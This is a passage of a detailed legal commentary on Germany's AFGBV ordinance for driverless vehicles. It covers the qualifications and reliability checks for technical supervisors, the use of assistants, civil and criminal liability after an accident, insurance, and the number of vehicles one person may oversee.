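### Proof of reliability

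The supervisor's reliability has to be documented with three papers:

- a certificate of conduct for submission to an authority (Führungszeugnis), which shows criminal convictions;
- an extract from the driving-licence register (Fahrerlaubnisregister), which shows the licences a person holds;
- an extract from the driver-fitness register (Fahreignungsregister), which shows traffic offences and the penalty points for them.

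The authority must treat anyone with more than three points as unreliable. Someone with no points may still be unreliable because of a criminal conviction, and the ordinance lets the authority decide which convictions matter for this work.

The rule on points almost certainly contains a drafting error. It excludes a person if more than three points are recorded "in dem Fahrerlaubnisregister" (the driving-licence register), but German law records points in the driver-fitness register. Read literally, the rule would therefore never exclude anyone.

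The sentence comes from the Bundesrat's committee recommendations of May 2022, which give the reasons for it. The draft already required an extract from the driver-fitness register, but the committees objected that the draft did not specify how many points a supervisor may have. The limit of three follows from the general points system, under which the authorities send a driver a written warning at four or five points. The committees also pointed to accompanied driving, where an experienced adult sits beside a young driver and may have no more than one point.

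An authority should therefore apply the limit to the driver-fitness register. A rejected candidate could object that a rule barring people from an occupation ought to name the right register. The objection would probably achieve little, because the authority could still rely on the general requirement of reliability in no. 4, for which it has the correct extract on file. But it would then have to give reasons for its assessment instead of counting points. Changing one word in the rule, so that it names the correct register, would resolve the problem.

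### Who submits the papers and who checks them

The keeper submits these three papers with its application for approval of the operating area. § 8(2) AFGBV does not require the degree certificate or proof of the manufacturer's training; for these, the keeper need only declare under § 8(1) no. 3 that the staffing requirements are met. However, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr assumes in its cost estimate that the keeper proves the qualifications at this stage, and the authority can demand further information under § 8(3), so it is sensible to enclose the certificates with the application.

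Bitkom proposed in February 2026 that keepers should no longer have to supply the register extracts. The KBA has direct access to both registers, so the state authorities could obtain the information from the KBA. This would save some paperwork without reducing safety. Bitkom suggests deleting the requirement from § 8(2), but that would not be enough because § 14(1) also requires the extracts.

The authority that approves the operating area must be satisfied that the supervisor is qualified. If the area crosses a state border, each state's authority decides for its own part after consulting the other (§ 9(4)). Two authorities may then assess the same supervisor's qualifications, and § 9 does not require either to accept the other's view of, for example, a mechatronics degree.

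A keeper that reports a new supervisor to the authority must supply the same papers for that person (§ 9(7)). The provision does not mention prior consent, so a new supervisor who meets the requirements can apparently start at once. If the authority later decides that the person is not qualified, the keeper bears the consequences.

A gap between two supervisors can put an operator's approval at risk. Suppose a small operator's only supervisor leaves and the replacement, a mechanical engineer, cannot attend the manufacturer's course for another three weeks. The operator has to leave its shuttles in the depot and also faces revocation of its approval. § 10(4) allows suspension, a milder measure, only for temporary problems with the road infrastructure, such as roadworks. It is hard to see why three weeks without a supervisor, with every vehicle parked, should have more serious consequences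 than three weeks of roadworks. Extending § 10(4) to staffing would solve this. Until then, having a second qualified supervisor is an inexpensive way for an operator to protect its approval.

The authority may not notice when a supervisor stops qualifying. It sees the register extracts when the keeper applies or changes staff. It can also check at any other time, but state authorities told the ministry to expect such checks in only about one operating area in ten each year. The keeper must report changes that affect the original application. However, § 14 does not require a supervisor who receives a fourth point to tell the keeper, so the employment contract should require it.

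### Four candidates

Suppose an operator of ten-seat shuttles receives four applications for the job of technical supervisor. A supervisor of these shuttles needs a class D1 licence. All four applicants have clean records, and none has attended the manufacturer's course yet.

| Candidate | Qualification under no. 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineer with a new Bachelor's degree and a car licence | Yes | Can be appointed after obtaining class D1 and completing the manufacturer's training |
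| Computer science graduate who has developed driving software | No | Cannot be appointed |
| Master vehicle mechanic with 15 years in a bus workshop | No | Cannot be appointed, but can be responsible for maintenance |
| Bus dispatcher with 20 years' service and a full bus licence | No | Cannot be appointed |

An electrical engineer who specialised in power grids and has never worked on a vehicle still meets the requirement in no. 1, because the only criterion is the field of the degree.

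Computer science is not among the fields listed in no. 1, so the computer science graduate does not qualify, however well they understand the shuttle's software. Neither experience nor the manufacturer's course can make up for the lack of a qualification in a listed field.

Under § 13(2) AFGBV, the standard qualification for the people responsible for the vehicle's technical upkeep is the master's examination in vehicle mechanics. Engineers and technicians from the fields listed in § 14(1) count as equivalent only if they work in the motor vehicle sector and can show at least three years' experience. In this shuttle company, the new graduate could therefore supervise the vehicles in traffic but could not be responsible for checking their brakes, while the mechanic could be responsible for the brakes but could not supervise the vehicles.

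After the manufacturer's training, the mechanic could be responsible for the extended check before service begins each day and the full inspection that every vehicle needs every 90 days. The daily check starts with a test drive and covers the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, safety electronics and sensors. But if a sensor fails at noon, the mechanic may not act as the supervisor who determines why the shuttle stopped and whether the stop was necessary.

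The level of education does not explain this, because the German Qualifications Framework, which ranks qualifications from 1 to 8, places the master craftsman, the state-certified technician and the Bachelor's degree all at level 6. The mechanic could qualify through a technician's course in automotive engineering, which normally takes two years of full-time study.

The dispatcher knows the streets, has driven buses and has dealt with stranded passengers for two decades. The Bundesrat's committees lowered the requirements for assistants with such people in mind, and both the dispatcher and the mechanic could apply for that role.

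People who have supervised vehicles during trials may face the same obstacle as the dispatcher. The KBA can exempt test operations from § 14, and § 16(3) requires only that those involved be sufficiently knowledgeable and reliable. Someone could therefore work as the technical supervisor on board a test shuttle for three years and still not qualify for the role in regular service.

### How the qualification rule came about

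The transport ministry's 2021 draft still listed the qualifications in an annex. In its comments of 13 September, *Entwurf der Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des Bundesministeriums für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur (BMVI)* (2021), the association Bitkom criticised them sharply. It argued that driverless passenger services could not be run economically under these rules and that autonomous vehicles would therefore not be possible in Germany.

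Bitkom accepted that a degree made sense for a technical supervisor in a leading role. It objected to requiring one for operational staff who talk to passengers or approve driving paths, and wanted the supervisor to be able to use such staff if they had the right training.

The version that the government sent to the Bundesrat in February 2022 moved the qualifications into § 14(1) but still required everyone who assisted the supervisor to be a master mechanic or the equivalent. Bitkom's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des Bundesministeriums für Digitales und Verkehr (BMDV)* (2022) repeated the criticism largely word for word. Only its forecast was more cautious, with large-scale regular operation now "hardly" possible economically.

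The Bundesrat's committees then disagreed about the requirements. The interior committee found them too lax and proposed the limit of three points. It argued that a supervisor must be able to oversee a complex system and recognise malfunctions and hazards. A clean driving record may indicate that someone is careful, but it is weak evidence that they can recognise a malfunction.

The transport committee feared that operators of larger fleets would not find enough highly qualified staff, particularly since they would be competing for them with the organisations that test and inspect vehicles. The economic committee shared this concern. It reported that most participants at a meeting of the states, the ministry and the KBA on 9 March 2022 saw no problem in delegating parts of the supervisor's work to trained specialists. Both committees therefore proposed easier access for assistants. They left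 the list of degrees for the supervisor unchanged, probably because there was less pressure to change it once other people could do much of the daily work.

The committees also corrected § 14(1), which referred to a fifth requirement that did not exist. The interior committee's new sentence in the same paragraph referred to the wrong register.

The act of 12 May 2026 amended the ordinance but did not change these rules. The current § 14, as published on Gesetze im Internet, is still the February 2022 draft with the committees' changes, including the slip.

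### Whether an engineering degree is the right test

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr justified the high requirements by citing the complexity of the vehicle and its driving function. It expected supervisors to understand this system fully, including how its operation affects safety in moving traffic. It also expected them to be able to identify sources of danger and error in the driving function through technical analysis and correct them.

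The last point does not fit the job, because a supervisor cannot repair the software from the control room and any change to an approved vehicle needs the KBA's consent. The Bundesrat's transport committee described the supervisor as limited by distance and by the lack of access to the programming, and concluded that operations would not become safer if everyone involved in supervision had to be equally highly qualified.

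The list of fields does not fit the ministry's reasoning either. If supervisors are supposed to find errors in a driving function, which consists largely of software, computer science should be near the top of the list. Instead, the fields are the same as those in § 13(2), where they make sense because that provision deals with brakes, steering and electrics. The drafters seem to have used one list for two different jobs.

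An engineering qualification helps with some of the duties in § 1f(2) StVG and hardly at all with others. To assess a manoeuvre, a supervisor has to judge gaps and speeds, know the traffic rules and anticipate what other road users will do. A former bus driver has practised this far more than most engineers. Deactivating a vehicle in response to its signal requires attention more than knowledge. For contact with passengers, a calm manner and some experience with frightened people are more useful than a degree.

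Engineering knowledge matters for evaluating the vehicle's status signals and for the investigation after every stop. Suppose a shuttle reports a failed sensor, and a minute later the sensor works again. The cause could be a loose connector, a brief drop in supply voltage or an error in the monitoring software. Someone who understands electrical systems is more likely to see that the fault may return and to keep the shuttle where it is, even though 20 passengers are waiting for its next run. This is the best argument for the rule, and it concerns a duty that the ordinance itself created in § 14(3).

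Bitkom replies that the degree does not improve safety because staff receive training on the particular system anyway. This argument is convincing for known faults, which the manufacturer can list and practise with trainees. It is weaker for unforeseen faults, where a supervisor can rely only on general understanding. The argument also depends on the quality of the training, and a single day would leave little time for practice.

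In its 2026 proposals, Bitkom applied the same idea to maintenance staff. It wants § 13(2) to accept a relevant apprenticeship, such as one as a mechatronics technician, combined with product-specific training by the manufacturer. It considers the current shortage of qualified people artificial.

Other companies also find the demands on supervisors too high, according to a 2024 study by the research institute Fraunhofer IAO, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages include in their review of regulatory obstacles. Such complaints are good evidence that the rule makes hiring difficult, but they are poor evidence about safety, because operators would save money with cheaper staff even if those staff performed less well.

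Neither the ministry nor the Bundesrat's committees cited a study or a task analysis to show that engineers make better supervisors. Dix and colleagues collected findings from traffic psychology on misjudged speeds and slow orientation in an unfamiliar scene, which an engineering course does not address. They had asked for a task analysis before anyone set the qualifications, but the ministry set them the following year without referring to one.

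Test operations could supply some of the missing evidence. Applicants for a test permit must plan to provide data on how often and for how long alternative manoeuvres were released, and the KBA may use these data to develop the rules (§ 16(3) and (4) AFGBV). But the KBA may collect the data only in non-personal form. They may show how many releases a shuttle needed in a month, but not whether an engineer or a dispatcher decided on them, unless somebody records that person's type of qualification without the name.

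A simulator study would be quicker. Engineers, mechanics and dispatchers could complete the same manufacturer's course and then deal with the same blocked lanes and technical faults. The researchers would count wrong releases and wrong diagnoses separately. If the dispatchers matched the engineers on the lanes but did worse on the faults, this would support splitting the job and requiring a technical qualification for whoever investigates the stops. If they matched the engineers on both, the case for requiring the degree would be very weak.

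Until such results exist, it is reasonable to require a supervisor with technical knowledge, because the technology is new and an authority can at least check a diploma easily. But the present list of qualifications is too narrow for this purpose. It could include computer science, mechatronics and the master's examination in vehicle mechanics without lowering the level of education. The ministry could also require supervisors to pass the practical test with simulated faults that their assistants already have to take, since it is much closer to the actual work than a degree in aircraft engineering.

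## Assistants, the employing organisation and liability

Section 14(2) AFGBV, in the consolidated text from Gesetze im Internet, allows the technical supervisor to use assistants to carry out the duties. Bus dispatchers and master mechanics, whom § 14(1) excludes from the supervisor's job, may therefore still work in the control room and approve manoeuvres. In a large fleet, assistants may well make most of the decisions, so it matters what the supervisor must still do in person and who is responsible for an assistant's mistake.

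### What an assistant needs

An assistant must be a natural person, and § 14(2) sets these conditions:

- the keeper's consent;
- at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor vehicle sector;
- training at the manufacturer at least once a year, covering how to handle the vehicle and any significant changes to it or its driving function;
- a practical test at the end of the training, including simulated operating faults;
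- a driving licence for the vehicle's class, if the assistant is to release manoeuvres or drive manually.

The ordinance requires no degree or vocational certificate and does not define the three years of experience. Bus drivers, dispatchers and mechanics clearly qualify. The term "Verkehrswesen" (transport) is broad enough to include a tram controller, and might include a traffic planner who has never dealt with a breakdown.

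The supervisor must document that each assistant has successfully completed the training. The ordinance sets no pass mark, but an assistant who fails the test has not completed the training and should not work at the desk until they pass. A lapsed certificate can put the approval of the whole operating area at risk.

An assistant who only talks to passengers or switches vehicles off needs no driving licence, but still needs three years' experience in transport and the yearly test, because contact with the occupants is one of the supervisor's statutory duties. A lorry mechanic therefore qualifies, but a call-centre employee with ten years' experience of reassuring customers does not.

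Bitkom criticised § 14 in February 2026 for mixing tasks that differ in function and for requiring formal degrees for operational support. The first criticism is justified, but the second does not apply to § 14(2), which does not require assistants to have a degree. Bitkom suggests following two industry documents, AVSC-I-04-2023 and SAE J3016, which divide remote assistance into dealing with vehicles and dealing with people. Under that division, the ordinance could require the fault test only for staff who deal with vehicles.

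The papers required by § 8(2) AFGBV and the limit of three penalty points are checks on the supervisor's reliability, and neither rule mentions assistants. An assistant with six points and a valid licence could therefore release manoeuvres, even though an engineer with four points could not be the supervisor. However, § 14(2) requires assistants to be "suitable", so the authority can still object to an assistant on that ground, and it can demand further information under § 8(3).

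§ 9(7) adds to the confusion by requiring the keeper to report any staff it deploys later and applying § 8(2) to them "accordingly". An assistant who joins in the second month might need papers that a colleague who started on the first day did not. A keeper can avoid the problem by collecting the same papers from everyone.

### Who may release a manoeuvre

§ 1d(3) StVG defines the technical supervisor partly by the power to release manoeuvres. Yet § 14(2) AFGBV implies that assistants release them too, since it requires those who do to hold a licence. If an assistant's desk also has a stop button, the assistant can do everything in the statutory definition. On a literal reading, the assistant would then be a technical supervisor and need an engineering qualification. The ordinance would then allow something that the act rules out, and the act takes precedence.

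The better reading separates the supervisor's powers from the appointment. Under § 13(6) AFGBV the keeper appoints the supervisor, and the definition sets out what the appointed person must be able to do. Other people do not become supervisors merely because they have access to the same controls. The government's 2021 bill, in the Bundestag paper, supports this reading. It authorised the ministry to regulate the qualifications of the people "involved in the operation" of the vehicle, which suggests that the drafters expected the supervisor to have colleagues.

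However, the supervisor must keep both powers. An engineer who has given them to the assistants and can no longer reach a vehicle from any desk does not meet the definition, so that vehicle has no supervisor. The duties in § 1f(2) StVG also remain the supervisor's, even when assistants help to fulfil them, because the provision does not mention anyone else.

It is less clear who may carry out the investigation that § 14(3) AFGBV requires after every stop. The provision refers to the person deployed as technical supervisor, which could mean that the engineer must investigate personally. But a vehicle that needs a release is normally already in the minimal-risk condition, which nobody may end before the investigation. If only the engineer could investigate, an assistant could hardly ever release a manoeuvre without calling the engineer first, and the permission in § 14(2) would be almost useless.

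Assistants must therefore be able to investigate at least simple stops, such as a stop behind a parked van. After a technical fault, the engineer should decide whether the stop was necessary and whether the vehicle may continue. The ordinance does not make this distinction, but it fits the best argument for requiring an engineering qualification, which concerns unforeseen faults.

### One engineer behind a shift of assistants

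Neither the act nor the ordinance limits the number of assistants or requires them to share a room with the supervisor. One engineer may therefore work with six assistants who handle the vehicles' requests, as long as the engineer can intervene in every vehicle and has time to do so. For instance, the engineer can examine a shuttle that has reported a sensor fault while two assistants assess blocked lanes for two other shuttles.

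The arrangement is doubtful if the engineer is asleep at home and the assistants run the night service alone. § 14(2) supports it by allowing assistants to help with the supervisor's duties in general, and § 8(1) no. 2 requires only that deactivation and release be possible at all times, without specifying who performs them. But under the Bundestag memorandum, the supervisor is expected to be ready at any time, which an engineer who first has to wake up and find a laptop is not.

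The second argument is stronger, because the act itself assigns the role to a particular person. If the only engineer on duty falls ill, the assistants should bring the vehicles to a safe stop unless a second engineer can take over at once. That engineer could probably work from a secure workstation in another city.

Most participants at the March 2022 meeting of the states, the ministry and the KBA accepted that *parts* of the work could be delegated, which supports letting a team assist an engineer but not replace one. The ordinance now largely permits the division of work that Bitkom asked for in 2021.

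Under § 14(2), the supervisor "may" use assistants if the keeper consents. Requiring consent is sensible, since the keeper pays the staff and may lose its approval if they are unqualified. In practice, a company will usually choose the assistants and schedule their shifts. Still, the wording allows a supervisor who believes that a new colleague cannot judge gaps in traffic to refuse that colleague's help. An employee may find this hard to do after the employer has scheduled the colleague.

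### A company as technical supervisor

Bitkom wants the law to let a legal person, such as a company, serve as technical supervisor, with its employees carrying out the various duties on its behalf. A natural person could still hold the role. Bitkom argues that tying the role to one individual makes it harder to run large fleets flexibly and efficiently. Parliament would have to amend § 1d(3) StVG, and the ministry would have to amend §§ 13(6) and 14 AFGBV with the Bundesrat's consent.

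Bitkom takes the United Kingdom's operator for vehicles with no user in charge as its model. In British law, a user in charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control of it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys without such a person.

The best argument for the proposal is that the company controls the working conditions. It decides how many people work a shift, how long they go without a break and which software they use. An engineer who considers a shift understaffed can complain but usually cannot hire anyone. § 13(6) AFGBV covers the keeper's rooms and IT systems but does not expressly require enough assistants. If the company itself held the supervisor's duties, it could not treat understaffing as its employee's responsibility.

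A company also does not resign or fall ill, so a small operator would no longer risk its approval whenever its only supervisor left.

The main argument against the proposal is the drafters' concern about internal organisation. The Bundestag memorandum gives no example, but a shuttle might report a fault that then disappears, and the operations manager might want the vehicle back on its route. A named supervisor has a personal duty to find out why it stopped and can refuse to restart it. If the company itself were the supervisor, the manager and the engineer overseeing the shuttle would both be acting for the same legal person, and the manager would normally outrank the engineer.

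The keeper, usually a company, must guarantee that someone fulfils the supervisor's tasks. If the same company could also be the supervisor, it would be guaranteeing its own performance. A separate control-room company would avoid this problem, but Bitkom's proposal does not require one. Nor does Bitkom propose a licence for the company, although the British model relies on licensed operators.

The case for a named person is therefore convincing for decisions about individual vehicles, but Bitkom has a good point about staffing and organisation. To address the main weakness, the law could keep an appointed engineer on every shift and expressly require the keeper to provide enough qualified staff and breaks. It could also prohibit the keeper from overruling the engineer's decision to leave a vehicle stationary.

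The amendments of May 2026 kept the requirement, in both the act and the ordinance, that the technical supervisor be a natural person. They are poor evidence of what parliament or the ministry thinks of Bitkom's proposal, because Bitkom published its paper in February, after the government's bill, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages date to 7 January 2026.

### Liability without a driver

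Accident victims in Germany can normally claim against both the vehicle's keeper and its driver, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain. The keeper is liable under § 7 StVG for damage arising from the operation of the vehicle, even if nobody was at fault. Only force majeure excludes this liability, and a failure of the vehicle's automation does not normally count as force majeure. The driver is liable under § 18 StVG only if at fault, but the law presumes fault, so the driver has to prove that he or she took proper care.

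The supervisor does not take the driver's place under § 18, but is liable under the general rule in § 823 of the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB) for a negligent or intentional breach of duty. The injured person must prove that breach, which can be difficult without knowing what was on the supervisor's screen.

Whether the supervisor was at fault makes little difference to most victims, because the keeper is liable anyway. They can also claim directly from the motor insurer under § 115 of the Insurance Contract Act, without first settling who was at fault. Proof of the supervisor's fault matters when the damage exceeds the maximum for liability without fault, which is €10 million for personal injury under § 12 StVG, because liability under § 823 BGB has no such maximum.

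§ 8 no. 1 StVG exempts keepers from liability without fault for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h on level ground. According to the Bundestag memorandum, this would have left victims of a slow driverless vehicle, such as a shuttle, with no claim under the act against either a driver or the keeper. The bill therefore excluded vehicles in autonomous operation from the exemption.

### How far the keeper answers for its staff

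The Bundestag memorandum states that a keeper who delegates the supervisor's tasks to someone else must generally accept that person's fault as its own for liability purposes, but it does not name the provision that leads to this result. The passage comments on an earlier wording, which required the keeper itself to fulfil the tasks. The enacted § 1f(1) no. 3 instead requires the keeper to guarantee that someone fulfils them, which makes attributing the fault to the keeper a little less obvious.

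Under general civil law, a transport company's liability to passengers differs from its liability to other road users. The company has a contract with its paying passengers and is responsible under § 278 BGB for the people it uses to perform that contract. It has no contract with a pedestrian or cyclist, whose claim against it as employer falls under § 831 BGB. That provision presumes that the employer chose or supervised the employee badly, but the employer can rebut the presumption by proving that it took proper care. The training records required by § 14(2) AFGBV would be useful evidence of that care.

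§ 14(2) permits the supervisor to use assistants "zur Erfüllung ihrer Pflichten" (to fulfil the supervisor's duties). If an assistant's mistake injures someone, the supervisor should be liable only for his or her own fault, for example for leaving an assistant at the desk after a failed test. The wording of § 14(2) closely resembles that of § 278 BGB, which makes a party answer for the fault of people it uses to perform an obligation. But § 278 applies only where an obligation, such as a contract, already exists between the parties, and the supervisor normally has none with the injured person.

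Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies run a service together. A municipal transport company might be the vehicles' keeper while a technology company runs the control room and employs the supervisor. In a position paper quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the Association of German Transport Companies (VDV) described responsibility and liability as unresolved in such cooperative projects, for example in cases of *Eignungsleihe*, where one company relies on another's qualifications. The injured person can still claim from the keeper, so the companies mainly need a contract that sets out who bears the cost afterwards.

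Bitkom would give the fleet operator the main responsibility for daily operation, because the operator controls monitoring, interventions and maintenance. The operator's liability would be separate from that of the manufacturer, the keeper and any intermediary that arranges journeys. This separation would help where the keeper owns the vehicles only on paper and somebody else runs them. In many fleets, however, the operator will already be the keeper.

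### Insurance of the supervisor

The 2021 bill (Bundestag paper) added a sentence to the Compulsory Insurance Act (Pflichtversicherungsgesetz) that requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to also insure "a person of the technical supervision" against liability. According to the bill, a supervisor can breach a duty and cause damage, which leads to claims as in any other traffic accident. The authorities may not register the vehicle without the insurance the act requires (§ 11(2) no. 3 AFGBV).

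The sentence does not mention assistants, a role the law did not yet include. The memorandum describes the insured person as the one who can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres. This description fits an assistant with both powers but not one who may only talk to passengers. There is therefore a good argument that the compulsory cover extends to assistants with both powers.

A keeper should therefore make sure that the policy expressly covers all assistants. Otherwise an injured person could sue an assistant whose cover the insurer disputes. German labour courts limit an employee's liability for slight negligence at work and require the employer to take over such claims when outsiders bring them, but this helps the assistant only if the employer can pay.

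### When the supervisor drives manually

A supervisor who gets into a defective shuttle and drives it away, or walks beside it and steers it by remote control, becomes its driver. From then on, § 18 StVG applies. If the supervisor scrapes a pedestrian while steering the shuttle into a parking bay, the law presumes negligence and the supervisor has to disprove it. When the same supervisor has only released a manoeuvre and an accident follows, the injured person has to prove the supervisor's negligence.

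The same applies to an assistant who drives, because the change depends on who controls the vehicle, not on job titles. Pressing the deactivation button alone does not make anyone a driver, because the vehicle then stops itself.

§ 8 no. 1 StVG exempts the keeper of a vehicle that cannot exceed 20 km/h from liability without fault. Parliament made an exception for driverless vehicles, but as worded in the Bundestag bill it covers only autonomous operation, so the exemption applies again once someone drives a slow shuttle manually. The presumption of fault against the driver also falls away, because § 18 depends on the keeper's liability. A pedestrian injured while someone drives the shuttle manually to the depot would therefore have to prove fault under the Civil Code, which is much harder than claiming for an injury during autonomous operation. Extending the exception to manual recovery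 of these vehicles would remove the difference.

### Criminal liability

§§ 1d to 1l StVG create no special criminal offence for the supervisor, so the general criminal law applies. Anyone who negligently injures another person can face a fine or up to three years in prison under § 229 of the Criminal Code (Strafgesetzbuch, StGB). § 222 allows up to five years for negligent killing. Neither provision requires the offender to be a driver.

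In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove personal fault. It would have to show that the person at the desk could have recognised the danger and that a careful decision would have prevented the injury. The keeper's liability without fault and the presumption in § 18 StVG do not apply. A supervisor is not guilty merely because an assistant made a mistake, but could be guilty of negligence if they knowingly left an incapable assistant in charge.

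German criminal law does not punish companies. A court or authority can fine a company under § 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences (Gesetz über Ordnungswidrigkeiten, OWiG) if one of its managers commits an offence that breaches the company's duties. Under Bitkom's proposal, a company could hold the supervisor's duties, but a prosecutor would still have to look for a human being who had acted negligently.

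### A cyclist injured after a release

Suppose a van blocks the lane and an assistant releases the shuttle to drive round it. The assistant is a former bus driver with a valid licence and a recent training certificate. When the assistant releases the shuttle, the rear camera shows a cyclist 25 metres behind, riding at 18 km/h, which is five seconds away. The shuttle pulls out just as the cyclist passes, and the cyclist breaks a leg. Treatment, lost earnings and compensation for pain come to €70,000.

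| Possible defendant | Legal basis | What the cyclist must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper, or its insurer directly | § 7 StVG; § 115 of the Insurance Contract Act | The injury, the loss, and that both arose from the operation of the shuttle |
| Assistant | § 823(1) BGB | That the assistant carelessly released the manoeuvre and thereby caused the injury |
| Supervisor | § 823 BGB | The supervisor's own fault, such as poor choice or supervision of the assistant |
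| Keeper as employer | § 831 BGB | That the assistant unlawfully caused the injury while doing the job; the keeper can then prove that it took proper care |
| Manufacturer | Product Liability Act; § 823(1) BGB | A defect, such as sensors that missed a clearly visible cyclist, and that it caused the injury |

The cyclist should claim from the insurer. The claim does not depend on who pressed the button or whether that person was careless. The insurer could argue that the cyclist was partly to blame, perhaps for overtaking when the shuttle was already indicating. If a court put the cyclist's share at 25%, the insurer would pay €52,500.

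A claim against the assistant is possible but harder to establish. The duties in § 1f(2) StVG bind the supervisor and may not apply to the assistant, but § 823(1) BGB allows a claim against anyone who carelessly injures another person. The cyclist would have to show that the rear image was visible on the assistant's screen and that a careful person would have waited. The assistant would have a stronger defence if the system had shown only the oncoming lane, although releasing a manoeuvre without a view to the rear could itself be careless.

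The data listed in § 1g StVG do not include the name of the person who released a manoeuvre. If five assistants were on shift when an accident happened, only the operator's own login records could show which of them released the manoeuvre. The operator should keep these records for its staff's sake too, since they can clear the four who were not involved.

The engineer supervising the shift probably did nothing wrong, because the assistant was qualified and § 14(2) allows assistants to release manoeuvres. If the assistant had failed the last practical test and the engineer had still put them on duty, a claim against the engineer would become realistic, and the keeper could hardly prove that it had selected its staff carefully. The cyclist's claim against the keeper would stay the same.

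A prosecutor could investigate the assistant for negligent bodily injury. Five seconds is enough time to notice a cyclist, but perhaps not while comparing four camera images, so the outcome of the case could depend on the design of the workstation.

After paying the cyclist, the insurer may try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A shuttle that pulls out in front of a visible cyclist may well be defective, even if someone has released the manoeuvre. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, such claims often fail because the systems are complex and access to their data is limited, so the claimant cannot prove a specific breach of duty. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof where technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and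 it applies only to products placed on the market after that date.

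## How many vehicles one person may oversee under the law and in current practice

German law sets no maximum number of vehicles per technical supervisor. Neither §§ 1d to 1l StVG nor the eighteen sections of the AFGBV (consolidated text, Gesetze im Internet) contain such a limit or prescribe a minimum number of supervisors or assistants for a fleet of a given size. A keeper may therefore put one person in charge of two shuttles or twenty, provided that person can fulfil the statutory duties for each.

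The Bundestag memorandum accepts one supervisor for several vehicles as long as the performance of the duties is assured "im Einzelfall" (in the individual case). It makes more sense to read this phrase as referring to the particular operation, that is, whether this keeper's staff can cope with this fleet on these streets, than to every single incident. All the vehicles could stop in the same minute, so covering every incident would require almost as many people as vehicles, and the permission would have little practical effect. Even when the phrase is read as referring to the operation, the staff must be able to handle foreseeable short peaks in requests and not just the average load.

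The ministry's 2025 remote-driving ordinance limits a remote driver to one vehicle at a time, but the 2022 rules set no figure for technical supervisors. A fair reason for leaving the number open is that any figure in 2022 would have been a guess, since how often a vehicle needs help depends on its software and route. The drafters did not give this reason.

### The 2024 assessment guideline

In February 2024 the transport ministry published an assessment guideline (Begutachtungsleitfaden) for operating areas in its official gazette, the Verkehrsblatt. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the guideline recommends requirements and criteria for applying §§ 7 to 9 AFGBV, so that authorities across the country decide consistently. It also explains how to judge whether an area is suitable.

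§ 9 also covers staffing, so such a document could appropriately include advice on it. A recommendation to authorities cannot bind a keeper, so any figure in it would take legal effect only when an authority wrote it into an approval. But an authority that normally followed the figure would need a reason to depart from it for one keeper, because German administrative law requires equal treatment of comparable cases.

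Bitkom wants the authorities to be required to apply an updated version of the guideline until a single body, perhaps the KBA, takes over the approvals. Companies fear that procedures will differ between states, according to the Fraunhofer IAO study that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages summarise. One state might, for example, allow one person to oversee ten vehicles and its neighbour only three, for the same shuttle with the same software.

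### Limits that follow from the duties

A keeper must prove that deactivation and release are possible at any time (§ 8(1) no. 2 AFGBV). This seems to require available staff as well as a working link and buttons, since § 10(1) no. 3 makes the approval depend on whether someone can actually carry out a deactivation or release during operation. The requirement would not be met if the only person on duty were busy with another vehicle for the next ten minutes.

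A single command could deactivate every vehicle in a large fleet at once. But a supervisor who stops twelve shuttles this way then has to contact the passengers in each one and investigate and document every stop.

The act does not prescribe a response time for releases, and a late answer mostly causes a traffic jam because the vehicle has usually stopped already. But if a manufacturer designs its shuttle to send the request 15 seconds before it would have to stop, only a supervisor who is free at that moment can answer in time. A keeper of such shuttles can employ more supervisors or accept more stops.

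Contact with passengers is harder to postpone, because the supervisor must establish it without delay whenever a vehicle enters the minimal-risk condition. If a network failure stops twelve shuttles at once and one supervisor spends two minutes on each, the last group waits 22 minutes after the link returns. The keeper could hardly call that delay unavoidable, since network failures are foreseeable. A recorded announcement would help calm passengers, but contact presumably means that they can also answer and report an injury. Delivery vehicles have no occupants, so the same staff can oversee more of them than shuttles.

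Training and driving licences divide a mixed fleet into smaller ones. Suppose a keeper runs twelve car-sized robotaxis from one manufacturer and four ten-seat shuttles from another. Three people are on duty:

- an engineer who is the technical supervisor, trained on both models and licensed for both;
- an assistant with the same licences and training on both models;
- an assistant with a car licence, trained only on the robotaxis.

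Each person nominally oversees an average of 5.3 vehicles, but only the engineer and the assistant trained on both models may release a manoeuvre for a shuttle. When that assistant takes a break, only the engineer can do this for the four shuttles. The engineer must also remain available for the whole fleet, since assistants cannot replace the supervisor. A keeper that buys a second make of vehicle may therefore need more staff even if its fleet does not grow.

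### A ratio as a condition of approval

An authority can fill the gap in the law for a particular operator. Under § 9(5) AFGBV, it may at any time attach conditions to the approval of an operating area if they are necessary to ensure the requirements in § 9(1) are met.

Section 9(1) no. 3, the obvious basis for a staffing ratio, refers to the personnel requirements in §§ 13 and 14, which regulate who is suitable but not how many suitable people a fleet needs. A keeper could argue that one qualified engineer satisfies these requirements for a fleet of any size. The authority could reply that § 13(6) requires the keeper to appoint someone for the supervisor's duties, and that appointing someone who cannot keep up with them is pointless.

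§ 9(1) no. 2 offers a firmer basis. It requires a suitable area, and under § 9(2) no. 3 an area is suitable only if the operation does not impair the safety and smooth flow of traffic there. Vehicles that block a lane for 15 minutes because nobody is free to respond impair the flow of traffic, even if the staff are well qualified.

Bitkom proposes deleting § 9(2) no. 3, because the KBA has already examined the same risks before granting the operating permit. That is reasonable for the vehicle's abilities, but when the KBA approves a model, it cannot know how many people a transport company will put on its night shift. If the ministry deletes the provision, it should explicitly require sufficient staffing elsewhere in the ordinance.

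A condition has to be necessary, so the authority needs reasons for the figure it chooses. This is difficult for a new service with no record. The authority can begin cautiously and relax the limit later. For a fleet of twenty shuttles it might set these stages:

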